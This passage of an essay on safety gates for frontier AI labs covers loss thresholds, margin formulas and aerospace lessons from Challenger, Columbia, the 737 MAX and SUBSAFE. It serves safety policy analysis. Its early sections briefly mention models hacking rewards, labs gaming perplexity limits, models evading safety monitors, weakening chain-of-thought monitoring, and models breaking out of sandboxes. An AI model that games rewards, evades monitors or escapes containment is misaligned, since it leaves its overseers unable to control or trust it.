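| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
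| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of capability, but a high loss doesn't guarantee a maximum. A gate depends on knowing the maximum, so although a low loss is a good reason to stop a model, a high loss is no reason to let one through.

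Kaplan's second worry is how labs would respond to such a limit. As Lorica (2026) summarises in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, labs would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The first effect is more troubling because models learn to hack rewards during reinforcement learning.

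Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* points out that changing the vocabulary changes the result. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/4. If the lab splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity falls from 4 to 2, although the model predicts the word as well as before. A lab near a limit would merge tokens instead, to raise the perplexity and make its model look less capable. Measuring per character would prevent this, but the labs would also need to agree on a hidden test text, because each now uses its own.

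I would not, however, take Kaplan's table as a refutation of Pachocki.

The models in it date from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz finds that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so the loss is more informative now than it was then. Kaplan also acknowledges that Pachocki proposed limits based on loss *and other measurements*.

Kaplan would use a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The monitor test is the most useful addition because it compares the model directly with the safeguard. A lab could sensibly use all of these measures and let any one of them block an advance. It would use compute and loss to decide when to test, and the tests of dangerous abilities to decide how much readiness it needs.

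### How large the margin has to be

The safety margin is the distance between the capability a lab's safeguards are proven for and the capability the lab has or will soon have. A lab that keeps advancing while it runs tests and builds safeguards needs a margin to cover the growth in the meantime. Suppose a lab has just measured its best model's capability as $c$ and decided that its safeguards are good enough for now.

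- $T$ is the time until the next test, when the lab can first notice that it needs more.
- $B$ is the time it then takes to build stronger safeguards and prove that they work.
- $E$ is the forecast error, meaning how many months early a given capability might arrive.
- $d$ is the time in which capability doubles.

Capability grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ before the next test and by a further $2^{B/d}$ while staff build the safeguards. An error in the forecast could add another $2^{E/d}$. Multiplying these gives the margin:

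$$M = 2^{(T+B+E)/d}$$

The safeguards the lab has today must already be proven for a capability of $M \times c$.

In an invented example, capability doubles every four months, safeguards take six months, tests come every two, and the forecast may be two months out. Then

$$M = 2^{(2+6+2)/4} = 2^{2.5} \approx 5.7$$

This happens to be close to the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy, though Anthropic measured its buffer in adjusted compute.

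Now halve the doubling time to two months and leave everything else alone:

$$M = 2^{(2+6+2)/2} = 2^{5} = 32$$

Halving the doubling time squares the margin. If the lab doesn't notice the change and keeps its old margin of 5.7, its models outgrow its safeguards:

| Months since the test | Capability, doubling every 4 months | Capability, doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (next test, work begins) | 1.4 | 2 |
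| 5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 8 (new safeguards ready) | 4 | 16 |

In the faster case, the lab uses up its margin after five months and spends the next three unprotected. By the end, its model is almost three times as capable as its safeguards were proven to handle. Testing every month would hardly help, since the required margin would still be about 23. Building safeguards in three months would bring it down to about 11. Even with constant testing and perfect forecasts, six months of building would require a margin of 8.

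The rates measured as of 2026 are a reason to take the faster case seriously. METR reported in 2025 that the length of task models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, with the other invented numbers unchanged, the required margin is only 2.7. But progress has since sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. Its April 2026 report found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures.

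METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used evidence from inside a lab. Most of the METR staff involved thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Doubling the speed of steady exponential growth halves its doubling time. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Being able to do tasks twice as long also doesn't make a model twice as dangerous, so none of these rates can be used directly in the formula for a particular hazard.

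The invented test interval and forecast error may also be too optimistic. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts show unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A lab moving at that speed could train two models between tests six months apart. In the original example, testing every six months would raise the margin from 5.7 to 11.

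Anthropic's frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on its version of the index. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. If the forecast error is five months instead of two, the margin in the original example has to be 9.5 months.

### Whether the strict order is circular

No lab could prove that its safeguards would work against a model 32 times as capable as any in existence, so a rule that requires this proof before the model is built appears impossible to meet.

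Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gives some history behind this objection, describing progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress". For example, labs could use chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, only after they had built models that reason this way. Pachocki also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI.

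More capable models can take away safety tools as well as provide them. In the same essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because its newer models are much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. His other example, training from human feedback, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers demonstrated the method in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots.

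Amodei makes a similar objection about 2023, when models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so a lab would have had little to study during a pause. But he believes that in 2026 even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

This argument is persuasive for alignment research but much less so for other safety work. In 2023, a lab could have secured its weights, built better sandboxes and learned to run decent tests without a deceptive model to study. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer a year later because the science of testing was immature, which suggests that a few months without capability advances would have been useful.

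A lab can avoid this circularity by separating making a model from using it. The rule counts a model's access as part of its capability, so a new model in a sealed sandbox needs less protection than the same model with unrestricted access to the company's systems. Before training, the lab must show that its containment and security will hold. It can then study the new model under restrictions, test alignment and monitoring on it, and give it wider access only when those tests succeed. Pachocki's call to "iteratively build up safety cases for more capable AIs" suggests a similar approach.

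Smaller steps make the first part easier. The formula for $M$ assumes that the lab never stops. If it waits at each gate until its safeguards are ready, capability hardly grows during the wait, and the margin has to cover only the next step and the forecast error. In the invented example, a step of half a doubling with an error of two months needs a margin of

$$2^{0.5 + 2/4} = 2$$

which is far more achievable than 5.7. The price is speed. Each half-doubling takes two months of ordinary progress. If every gate adds two months of retesting, the lab doubles its capability every eight months rather than every four. If every gate needs six months of new safeguard work, it takes 16.

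Labs don't fully control how much capability increases at each step. Staff can pause reinforcement learning to test the model, but pretraining a new model is a larger jump. Kaplan says that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, whereas Pachocki admits that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI. A lab can tolerate a surprise in alignment while the model is still in the sandbox, but not a surprise in the model's ability to break out. Containment therefore needs the largest safety margin, and the lab has to prove that containment will hold before training starts.

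## How has schedule pressure defeated readiness checks in spaceflight and aviation?

On paper, the US space shuttle had a stricter readiness check than most of those in the AI labs' frameworks. Before each flight, contractors certified their hardware in writing, and three further levels of NASA management reviewed it. NASA still launched Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in January 2003 with faults that its engineers had known about for years, and fourteen astronauts died. Investigators later reconstructed both decisions from memos, charts and testimony, so we can see where the check failed.

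### Challenger and the flight rate

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built from steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. On Challenger, a joint in the right booster leaked, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, traced the leak to a faulty design and found that the way NASA had decided to launch was seriously flawed.

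NASA had promised the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical, which required many flights a year. In 1985, it flew nine missions, which already strained its staff. It scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990. Challenger needed roughly 300 parts, and technicians took 45 of them from other shuttles because spares had not arrived. Flights were also coming too fast for NASA to learn from one before the next. It held Challenger's main readiness review while the preceding mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining the preceding mission's boosters and reported more O-ring damage.

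This pressure came from the programme's own plans. The Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for a launch that day, and everyone with a key role in the decision testified under oath that no one had.

### The constraint that NASA kept waiving

Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The gas first damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. From December 1982, NASA listed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In June 1985, engineers examining a booster from an earlier flight found that the first O-ring in its nozzle joint had never sealed and that gas had begun to erode the second.

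Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, this blocked launches until staff had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger. He told the Commission that a constraint meant the problem had to be addressed at the readiness review, by presenting data on whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience. This test was much weaker than the written one, because every damaged flight became part of that experience.

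The senior managers who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report them. In December 1985, after a request from Marshall, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problems in the tracking system even though it was still looking for a fix. When Rogers asked why, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error.

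Enforcing the constraint might not have prevented the accident, because it concerned the nozzle joint and Challenger leaked at a field joint, where two booster segments met. Some senior managers also knew about the damage. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters on the history of damage to all the joints, and recommended that the shuttle keep flying. The Commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to require action before the next flight.

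### The night before the launch

On 27 January, NASA postponed the launch to the next morning because of crosswinds. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) that morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had produced some of the most worrying damage. O-rings had to seal within a fraction of a second in flight, but in a bench test at 50°F (10°C), a compressed O-ring had not sprung back into contact with the metal after ten minutes.

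That evening, Thiokol's engineers joined a conference call with NASA managers. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

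Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior executive present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

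The engineers had a better case than they managed to present. Participants compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, and these showed no clear pattern, since one had launched at 75°F. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

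If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.003$$

This overstates the case somewhat, because the dividing line was drawn after the results were known. But neither NASA nor Thiokol had made the comparison, and they were about to launch at a temperature far below any in the table.

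Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass the dispute up the chain of command. Marshall's director had heard of Thiokol's concern at about seven that evening, before the main call, and learned at five the next morning that the two sides had resolved it in favour of launching. The shuttle programme manager, the head of spaceflight at headquarters and the launch director heard nothing about it. The launch director testified that they would not have launched if they had known. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

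### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called NASA's gradual acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance. When an event violates the design and nothing terrible follows, people start to treat it as normal. They then judge the next event, which may be slightly worse, by this new standard instead of the original one. In terms of the rule for AI labs, the required readiness $N_h$ falls without anyone deciding to lower it.

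NASA's O-ring safety margins show how this happened. In March 1984, NASA accepted the O-ring problem because its analysis put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 6%. Mulloy later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of about two and a half. He had divided 0.125 inches, from a later test, by 0.053 inches, the worst damage yet seen in a field joint. His arithmetic was right, but he compared the limit with the worst damage so far instead of the calculated maximum.

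In 1985, an O-ring in a space shuttle booster's nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the predicted maximum. NASA blamed a leak test that had failed to reveal a bad seal, and raised the test pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage to the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

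Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Those rules allowed waivers, and Mulloy could point out that no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* says Vaughan blamed features of NASA's culture, including rule-following, production pressure and allegiance to hierarchy. If Vaughan is right, punishing rule-breakers would have done little to prevent the next accident.

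The record only partly supports this. Marshall broke the rule about reporting launch constraints, and the programme manager testified that some of the 1985 reviews had bypassed the documented channels. But the launch did not require anyone to falsify a test or defy an order. Each waiver looked much like the last, and the reviews continued on schedule.

### Columbia and 19 February 2004

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) applied Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", to the loss of insulating foam from the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original design did not allow any foam to come loose, because the tiles that protected the shuttle during re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Foam came off on most flights anyway, and after enough safe landings, NASA began to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

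The schedule pressure on Columbia came from the International Space Station programme. By 2001, the station was late and over budget, and the White House adopted what became known as a performance gate. NASA had two years to show that it could control costs and keep to its plans, or the station would stay at a reduced size. NASA planned to complete that reduced version by launching a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The performance gate was meant to control spending, but it also gave managers a strong reason to weaken the checks that protected crews.

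Managers considered the date realistic when they approved it, but it did not change after delays used up the spare time. By late summer 2002, NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. Senior officials told the Board that there had been no undue pressure, but staff in both programmes described a good deal of it, and the Board believed the staff.

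In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off near the strut that joined the fuel tank to the shuttle and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had classified every earlier loss it had noticed from that spot. That would have required NASA to fix the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers instead gave the tank team an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight as well.

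At the readiness review for the November flight, the tank project argued that the part's design had not changed, which was wrong, and that foam had never yet caused dangerous damage. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further loss from that area at 99%. The Board later counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss during the two flights before the new deadline was

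$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.19$$

NASA knew of only four of the seven at the time, but even four would make the rate several times higher than its estimate. Linda Ham, who later chaired Columbia's mission management team, attended the review and did not question the reasoning, though she called it "lousy" during Columbia's flight. The managers also had a legitimate reason to hurry, because a long delay would have kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit.

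Foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after liftoff on 16 January 2003. Engineers tried three times to obtain pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers asked whether the pictures were mandatory, which the engineers could hardly show without first seeing the damage. The managers declined both the pictures and an inspection by the crew. When debris hit the shuttle Atlantis in 1988, mission control had the crew inspect it by camera the next day. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a rescue that might have saved the crew if NASA had learned of the damage in time.

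### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the new one without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines, and it agreed to compensate Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. The US House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, connects the goal of avoiding this training to the treatment of MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot.

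For the Boeing 737 MAX, the readiness check was certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew of this result but did not tell the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. In 2016, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, unaware that Boeing had just made it more powerful. False sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

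In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey predates the crashes, so hindsight could not have affected the answers. The committee had no comparable figure for a programme that went well, so it is unclear whether 39% was unusually high.

### Starliner, and launches that waited

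Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time in June 2024, and several of its thrusters failed as it approached the space station. In a report released in February 2026, NASA's investigators criticised decision-making and leadership as well as the hardware. Thrusters had also malfunctioned on earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA and Boeing had gone ahead with the crewed flight without fully establishing why. NASA wanted a second company to carry its astronauts, and it acknowledged that this goal had influenced technical decisions.

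NASA did enforce a readiness check on the same mission. Boeing argued that Starliner could bring its two astronauts home, but NASA was not satisfied and sent it back empty. The capsule landed safely. The astronauts waited for a SpaceX capsule, and a trip planned for about a week lasted nine months. Starliner's safe landing does not show that NASA's caution was a mistake, just as 24 successful shuttle launches did not show that the O-rings were safe.

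The shuttle programme was also capable of delaying launches for safety. In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded the whole fleet four weeks before Columbia's planned launch, after routine maintenance on Discovery revealed technical problems, including cracks in the engine flowliners, which are part of the propellant system. The Board thought that NASA had handled these problems well, even though the delay used up the remaining schedule margin. Yet within months the programme was flying with unexplained foam losses.

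One plausible reason is that the cracks were new, while the foam was a familiar problem. Managers may also find it easier to stop for a condition they have already agreed on. The day before Challenger's launch, they stopped for crosswinds, which they already treated as grounds for a delay, but not for cold joints, for which they had no limit. These examples are too few to establish a rule, but they give a lab reason to write its stopping conditions well before it needs them.

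### What accident reports cannot show

Accident investigators start with a disaster and work backwards, so they find the waivers that came before it but miss waivers that were not followed by an accident. To measure how dangerous schedule pressure is, they would need to know how often hurried programmes succeed and how often unhurried ones fail. The Challenger and Columbia investigators did not have those figures.

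Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The commission reached that conclusion after the explosion. Before it, Boisjoly had admitted he could not quantify his concern, and NASA had many other components to worry about. The witnesses also had reputations to protect. Mason and Lund remembered the discussion off the line as calm and rational, but Boisjoly remembered being ignored.

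Documents written before the accidents are better evidence than those written afterwards. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In December 2002, a review group told NASA that the Node 2 date carried significant risk. These documents show that people saw the danger and that the readiness checks did not stop the flights, but they cannot show that the deadline was the deciding cause. Managers who believed foam strikes were harmless might have flown even without a deadline.

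### How the checks wore down

The most damaging change was that the burden of proof was reversed. Lund told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that this was impossible. Five of the six field joints held, so no correct analysis could have proved that they would all fail. The engineers could only have shown that failure had become much more likely. A reviewer who demands proof that a launch will fail will therefore approve nearly every risky launch, including those with a one in ten chance of disaster.

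Waivers became routine because managers counted each successful flight under a waiver as evidence for granting the next one. By early 1986, the practice extended well beyond the O-rings. NASA had granted several safety waivers for Centaur, a rocket stage full of volatile propellant that it planned to carry inside the shuttle in May. Missing that launch window would have meant waiting a year. After Challenger, NASA set aside more than $75 million for Centaur improvements that it had not approved for the May flights. It is impossible to know whether Centaur would have flown without them.

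Managers also redefined criteria to fit the date, usually by moving a problem into a category with weaker obligations rather than announcing a lower standard. The foam loss became an "action", for example, and Boeing's staff proposed to fold MCAS into an older system. Feynman described the process as subtle and often supported by "apparently logical arguments". Each argument is hard to fault on its own, so a reviewer has to compare the current standard with the original as well as with the previous one.

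Shortened tests are even harder to notice than waivers, which at least leave a signed record. When managers drop a test from the plan, every remaining test may still pass, and reviewers see what looks like a complete set of good results. To meet the Node 2 date, NASA reduced structural inspections of the shuttle, cut back testing of the new station section and ran more jobs in parallel. It also let training lapse, and seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's last mission.

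## How does aerospace give engineers the power to refuse?

The engineers who worried about Challenger and Columbia were free to object, but the managers who heard them were also responsible for the launch schedule. After Columbia, investigators wanted NASA to take certain decisions away from those managers and give them to a technical authority, a person or office outside the project's chain of command that controls the technical requirements and any waivers. NASA has tried two versions since. The US Navy has run a similar system for its submarines for decades, and aircraft makers work under a weaker one.

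### Recommendation 7.5-1

In 2003, the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget, safety, technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, whom Warwick quoted for FlightGlobal. In recommendation 7.5-1, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority with at least eight duties:

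| Duty | Problem the Board had found |
|---|---|
| Set technical standards for every shuttle project | Programme managers controlled both the requirements and the schedule |
| Grant all waivers of those standards | Managers could waive a requirement that stood in their way |
| Analyse trends and risks | NASA missed the trend in foam losses |
| Own the failure analyses and hazard reports | Many reports rested on subjective judgements, such as experience from earlier flights |
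| Analyse hazards across the whole shuttle | The integration office covered every system except the orbiter, which the foam struck |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | Managers had put a foam strike in a category with weaker obligations |
| Verify launch readiness independently | The programme controlled the engineering and safety advice that its own review relied on |
| Approve the plan for recertifying the shuttle | Hardware was ageing, and NASA had put off safety upgrades |

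The Board wanted the authority to be funded directly by NASA headquarters and to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA had already tried independence without these conditions. After Challenger, it set up a safety office at headquarters, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere. GAO found in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA kept that arrangement, and during Columbia's last flight its safety staff were largely silent.

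In 2002, before the accident, a task force had suggested a simpler design in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety office would each hold a "key" to every launch. The Board thought this imperfect but agreed that someone independent should be able to stop a launch. Its own recommendation went further. A keyholder who arrives at the end sees only the evidence that the programme has gathered, so the technical authority would also control the standards and hazard reports behind that evidence.

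### NASA's first version and the MIT simulation

According to SpaceNews, NASA chose Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to build the new authority. He had briefed the Board on the Navy's submarine safety programme. NASA's chief engineer then delegated power to named experts called technical warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle orbiter, and others for an engineering discipline across the agency. They approved standards and waivers, charged their work to a central fund, and ranked equally with programme managers on questions of human safety. "Trusted agents" around NASA collected and analysed data for them. According to SpaceRef, the task group that reviewed NASA's return to flight thought this met the Board's intent.

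NASA also asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to look for ways the plan might fail. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident can happen even when every component works, because the organisation has stopped keeping its decisions within safe limits.

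They began with the hazard that the authority was meant to prevent, which was bad engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. They wrote requirements for avoiding it, such as having highly qualified experts make the technical decisions. They then worked out which part of NASA was responsible for each requirement, and found some gaps and some overlaps. Finally, they asked how each part could go wrong, and sorted the answers into four types:

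- The authority approves something unsafe.
- It forbids something safe.
- It takes too long to decide.
- It decides well, but the decision has too little effect on what NASA builds and flies.

This produced a list of 250 risks, most of which the researchers thought important. Two of the four types of risk concern an authority that is too strict or too slow. Such an authority loses support, and then people stop listening to it even when it is right.

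The team built a computer model of the shuttle programme to see how that might happen over time. The model had nine linked parts, including launch rate, safety staffing and management's sense of success. They ran it 200 times, varying the settings for the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, its influence rose quickly and then collapsed.

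The collapse began when the authority had too few staff or too little support. Problems waiting for investigation piled up, and the trusted agents, who also had project work to do, cut corners. Their fixes became less effective, which led to more incidents and a longer backlog. By the time accidents persuaded managers to spend more on safety, the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to make much difference. The overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

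Even in the successful runs, influence slowly declined. Years without an accident made safety look like a solved problem, so managers moved resources elsewhere.

The simulation also suggested watching the backlog of investigations. It gave earlier warning than a growing number of waivers, a more obvious sign that became significant in the model only once risk was already rising fast. The team thought one of the most promising indicators was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige.

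Dulac and colleagues built their model from interviews, accident reports, books and their own experience of NASA. So the share of successful runs reflects the settings they chose and is not an estimate of NASA's chances. NASA also replaced the plan soon afterwards, so nobody could compare the simulation with events. The list of ways to fail is more useful than the percentages. One item on it is clear without a simulation, because the plan shielded warrant holders from project budgets and schedules but did not shield the trusted agents who supplied much of their information.

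### The replacement, and how a dissent travels

In 2006, a new NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority from the network of warrant holders to the agency's existing engineering departments. NASA's 2007 rules created three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters. They cover all of NASA's spaceflight programmes, whereas the Board's recommendation covered only the shuttle.

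According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, a project's chief engineer sits on the project's boards, but the engineering department appraises their work, and their funding is separate from the project's. If the project wants to depart from an agency requirement, the technical authority's answer is binding. The project manager can accept it, appeal to a higher level or withdraw the request.

Projects still control any requirements they set for themselves. Suppose NASA requires a safety factor of $N$ for a pressure tank, and a project adds a margin $m$ because it is unsure of the technology. The project may later drop $m$ on its own, but it needs the authority's approval to go below $N$.

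An engineer who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent. NASA (2023) defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the person believes is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. The project manager and the technical authority first try to resolve it at their own level. If they fail, they take it together to the manager and technical authority at the next level. A dispute can go all the way to the administrator, so a manager can't decline to pass it on, as Marshall's managers did before Challenger.

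A serious weakness of this process is that a programme manager may generally proceed "at risk" before the dissent is resolved, as long as the next level up knows. NASA says people should resolve it first whenever possible. Proceeding is reasonable for a design choice that engineers can reverse, but with a launch, the accident could happen before anyone rules on the dissent.

NASA kept the independence that the Board wanted to some degree. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) summarises a review from that year, which ended in a decision to keep the separate funding. The follow-up, NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018), called for a plan to deal with a funding risk to the health and medical authority. The rules at one field centre, the NASA Ames Research Center, give engineers a reporting chain outside project management for waivers, anomalies and dissents.

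Other changes brought the authority closer to the projects. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* allows an engineering authority to also serve as a project's systems engineering manager, subject to special provisions. In some cases, the programme manager must agree to the appointment. NASA considers the double role compatible with its principle that people cannot grade their own work, but it is hard to see how someone could impartially judge a waiver that their own team needs. Projects also pay the working engineers who do the detailed analysis. These engineers cannot hold technical authority, but the people who hold it depend on their results. The MIT team found much the same weakness in the trusted agents.

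NASA therefore kept the engineers' power over waivers but gave up some of their distance from the programs. It may have gained better information in return, because an engineer who attends every board meeting hears about problems early. The system did not stop NASA from flying a crew on Starliner in 2024, even though NASA had not fully explained the spacecraft's thruster faults.

### SUBSAFE

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the understanding that this would not delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard. If the same was true of the rest, the submarine had

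$$0.14 \times 3{,}000 = 420$$

bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room.

Sullivan (2003) described the programme to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The programme's narrow purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and to bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

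SUBSAFE divides power among three offices. A programme manager builds or repairs the submarine and manages cost and schedule. The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to accept any departure from them. A safety and quality office runs audits and checks compliance. Before a submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the case for it to a senior official, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

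They base the decision on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records, pressure-test results and signed work forms. If the evidence is missing, the Navy does not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". A manager's confidence therefore cannot make up for a missing test.

The Navy then audits the evidence in two ways. It examines a sample of the work on a particular submarine, and it examines the organisations that do such work, including private shipyards, the fleet and its own headquarters.

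Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented.

The difference is too large to be luck. However, SUBSAFE was not the only thing that changed, since the earlier period goes back to the small and primitive boats of 1915. The three-way split doesn't explain the whole record either, because the Navy made the safety and quality office an independent organisation only in 1985, 22 years into the programme. By then, components that SUBSAFE covered had been involved in a series of incidents. A senior review found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and said that people had begun to treat standards as goals. Even the best-known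 example of technical authority had started to weaken, and the Navy caught the problem by auditing its own programme before it lost a submarine.

SUBSAFE has also benefited from a stable technology. The Navy changed its safety criteria 37 times in the first 11 years, then put them in a manual in 1974. That manual was still the basis of the programme in 2003. The organisation builds and operates one kind of product, and it introduced new features such as electronic steering with particular care. Refusing waivers is much easier when people have had decades to learn which requirements matter. An authority over a fast-changing technology such as frontier AI would have to write its standards while enforcing them.

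The Board also looked at how the US Air Force launches rockets, which change more than submarines do. The Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that faces no cost or schedule pressure from the launch programme, reviews each vehicle from the design stage onwards and certifies in a letter that it is ready. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Independent review probably explains some of the difference, but the two groups also had different customers and rockets.

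### Company employees who act for the regulator

The FAA relies on manufacturers' own engineers for much of its certification work because it lacks the staff to check every detail of a new airliner. It used to appoint these engineers individually. In 2009, it instead authorised a unit within Boeing, and the company chose and managed the unit's members. An engineer in this unit could refuse approval on the government's behalf, but Boeing, which wanted to deliver aircraft, paid them and decided their promotions.

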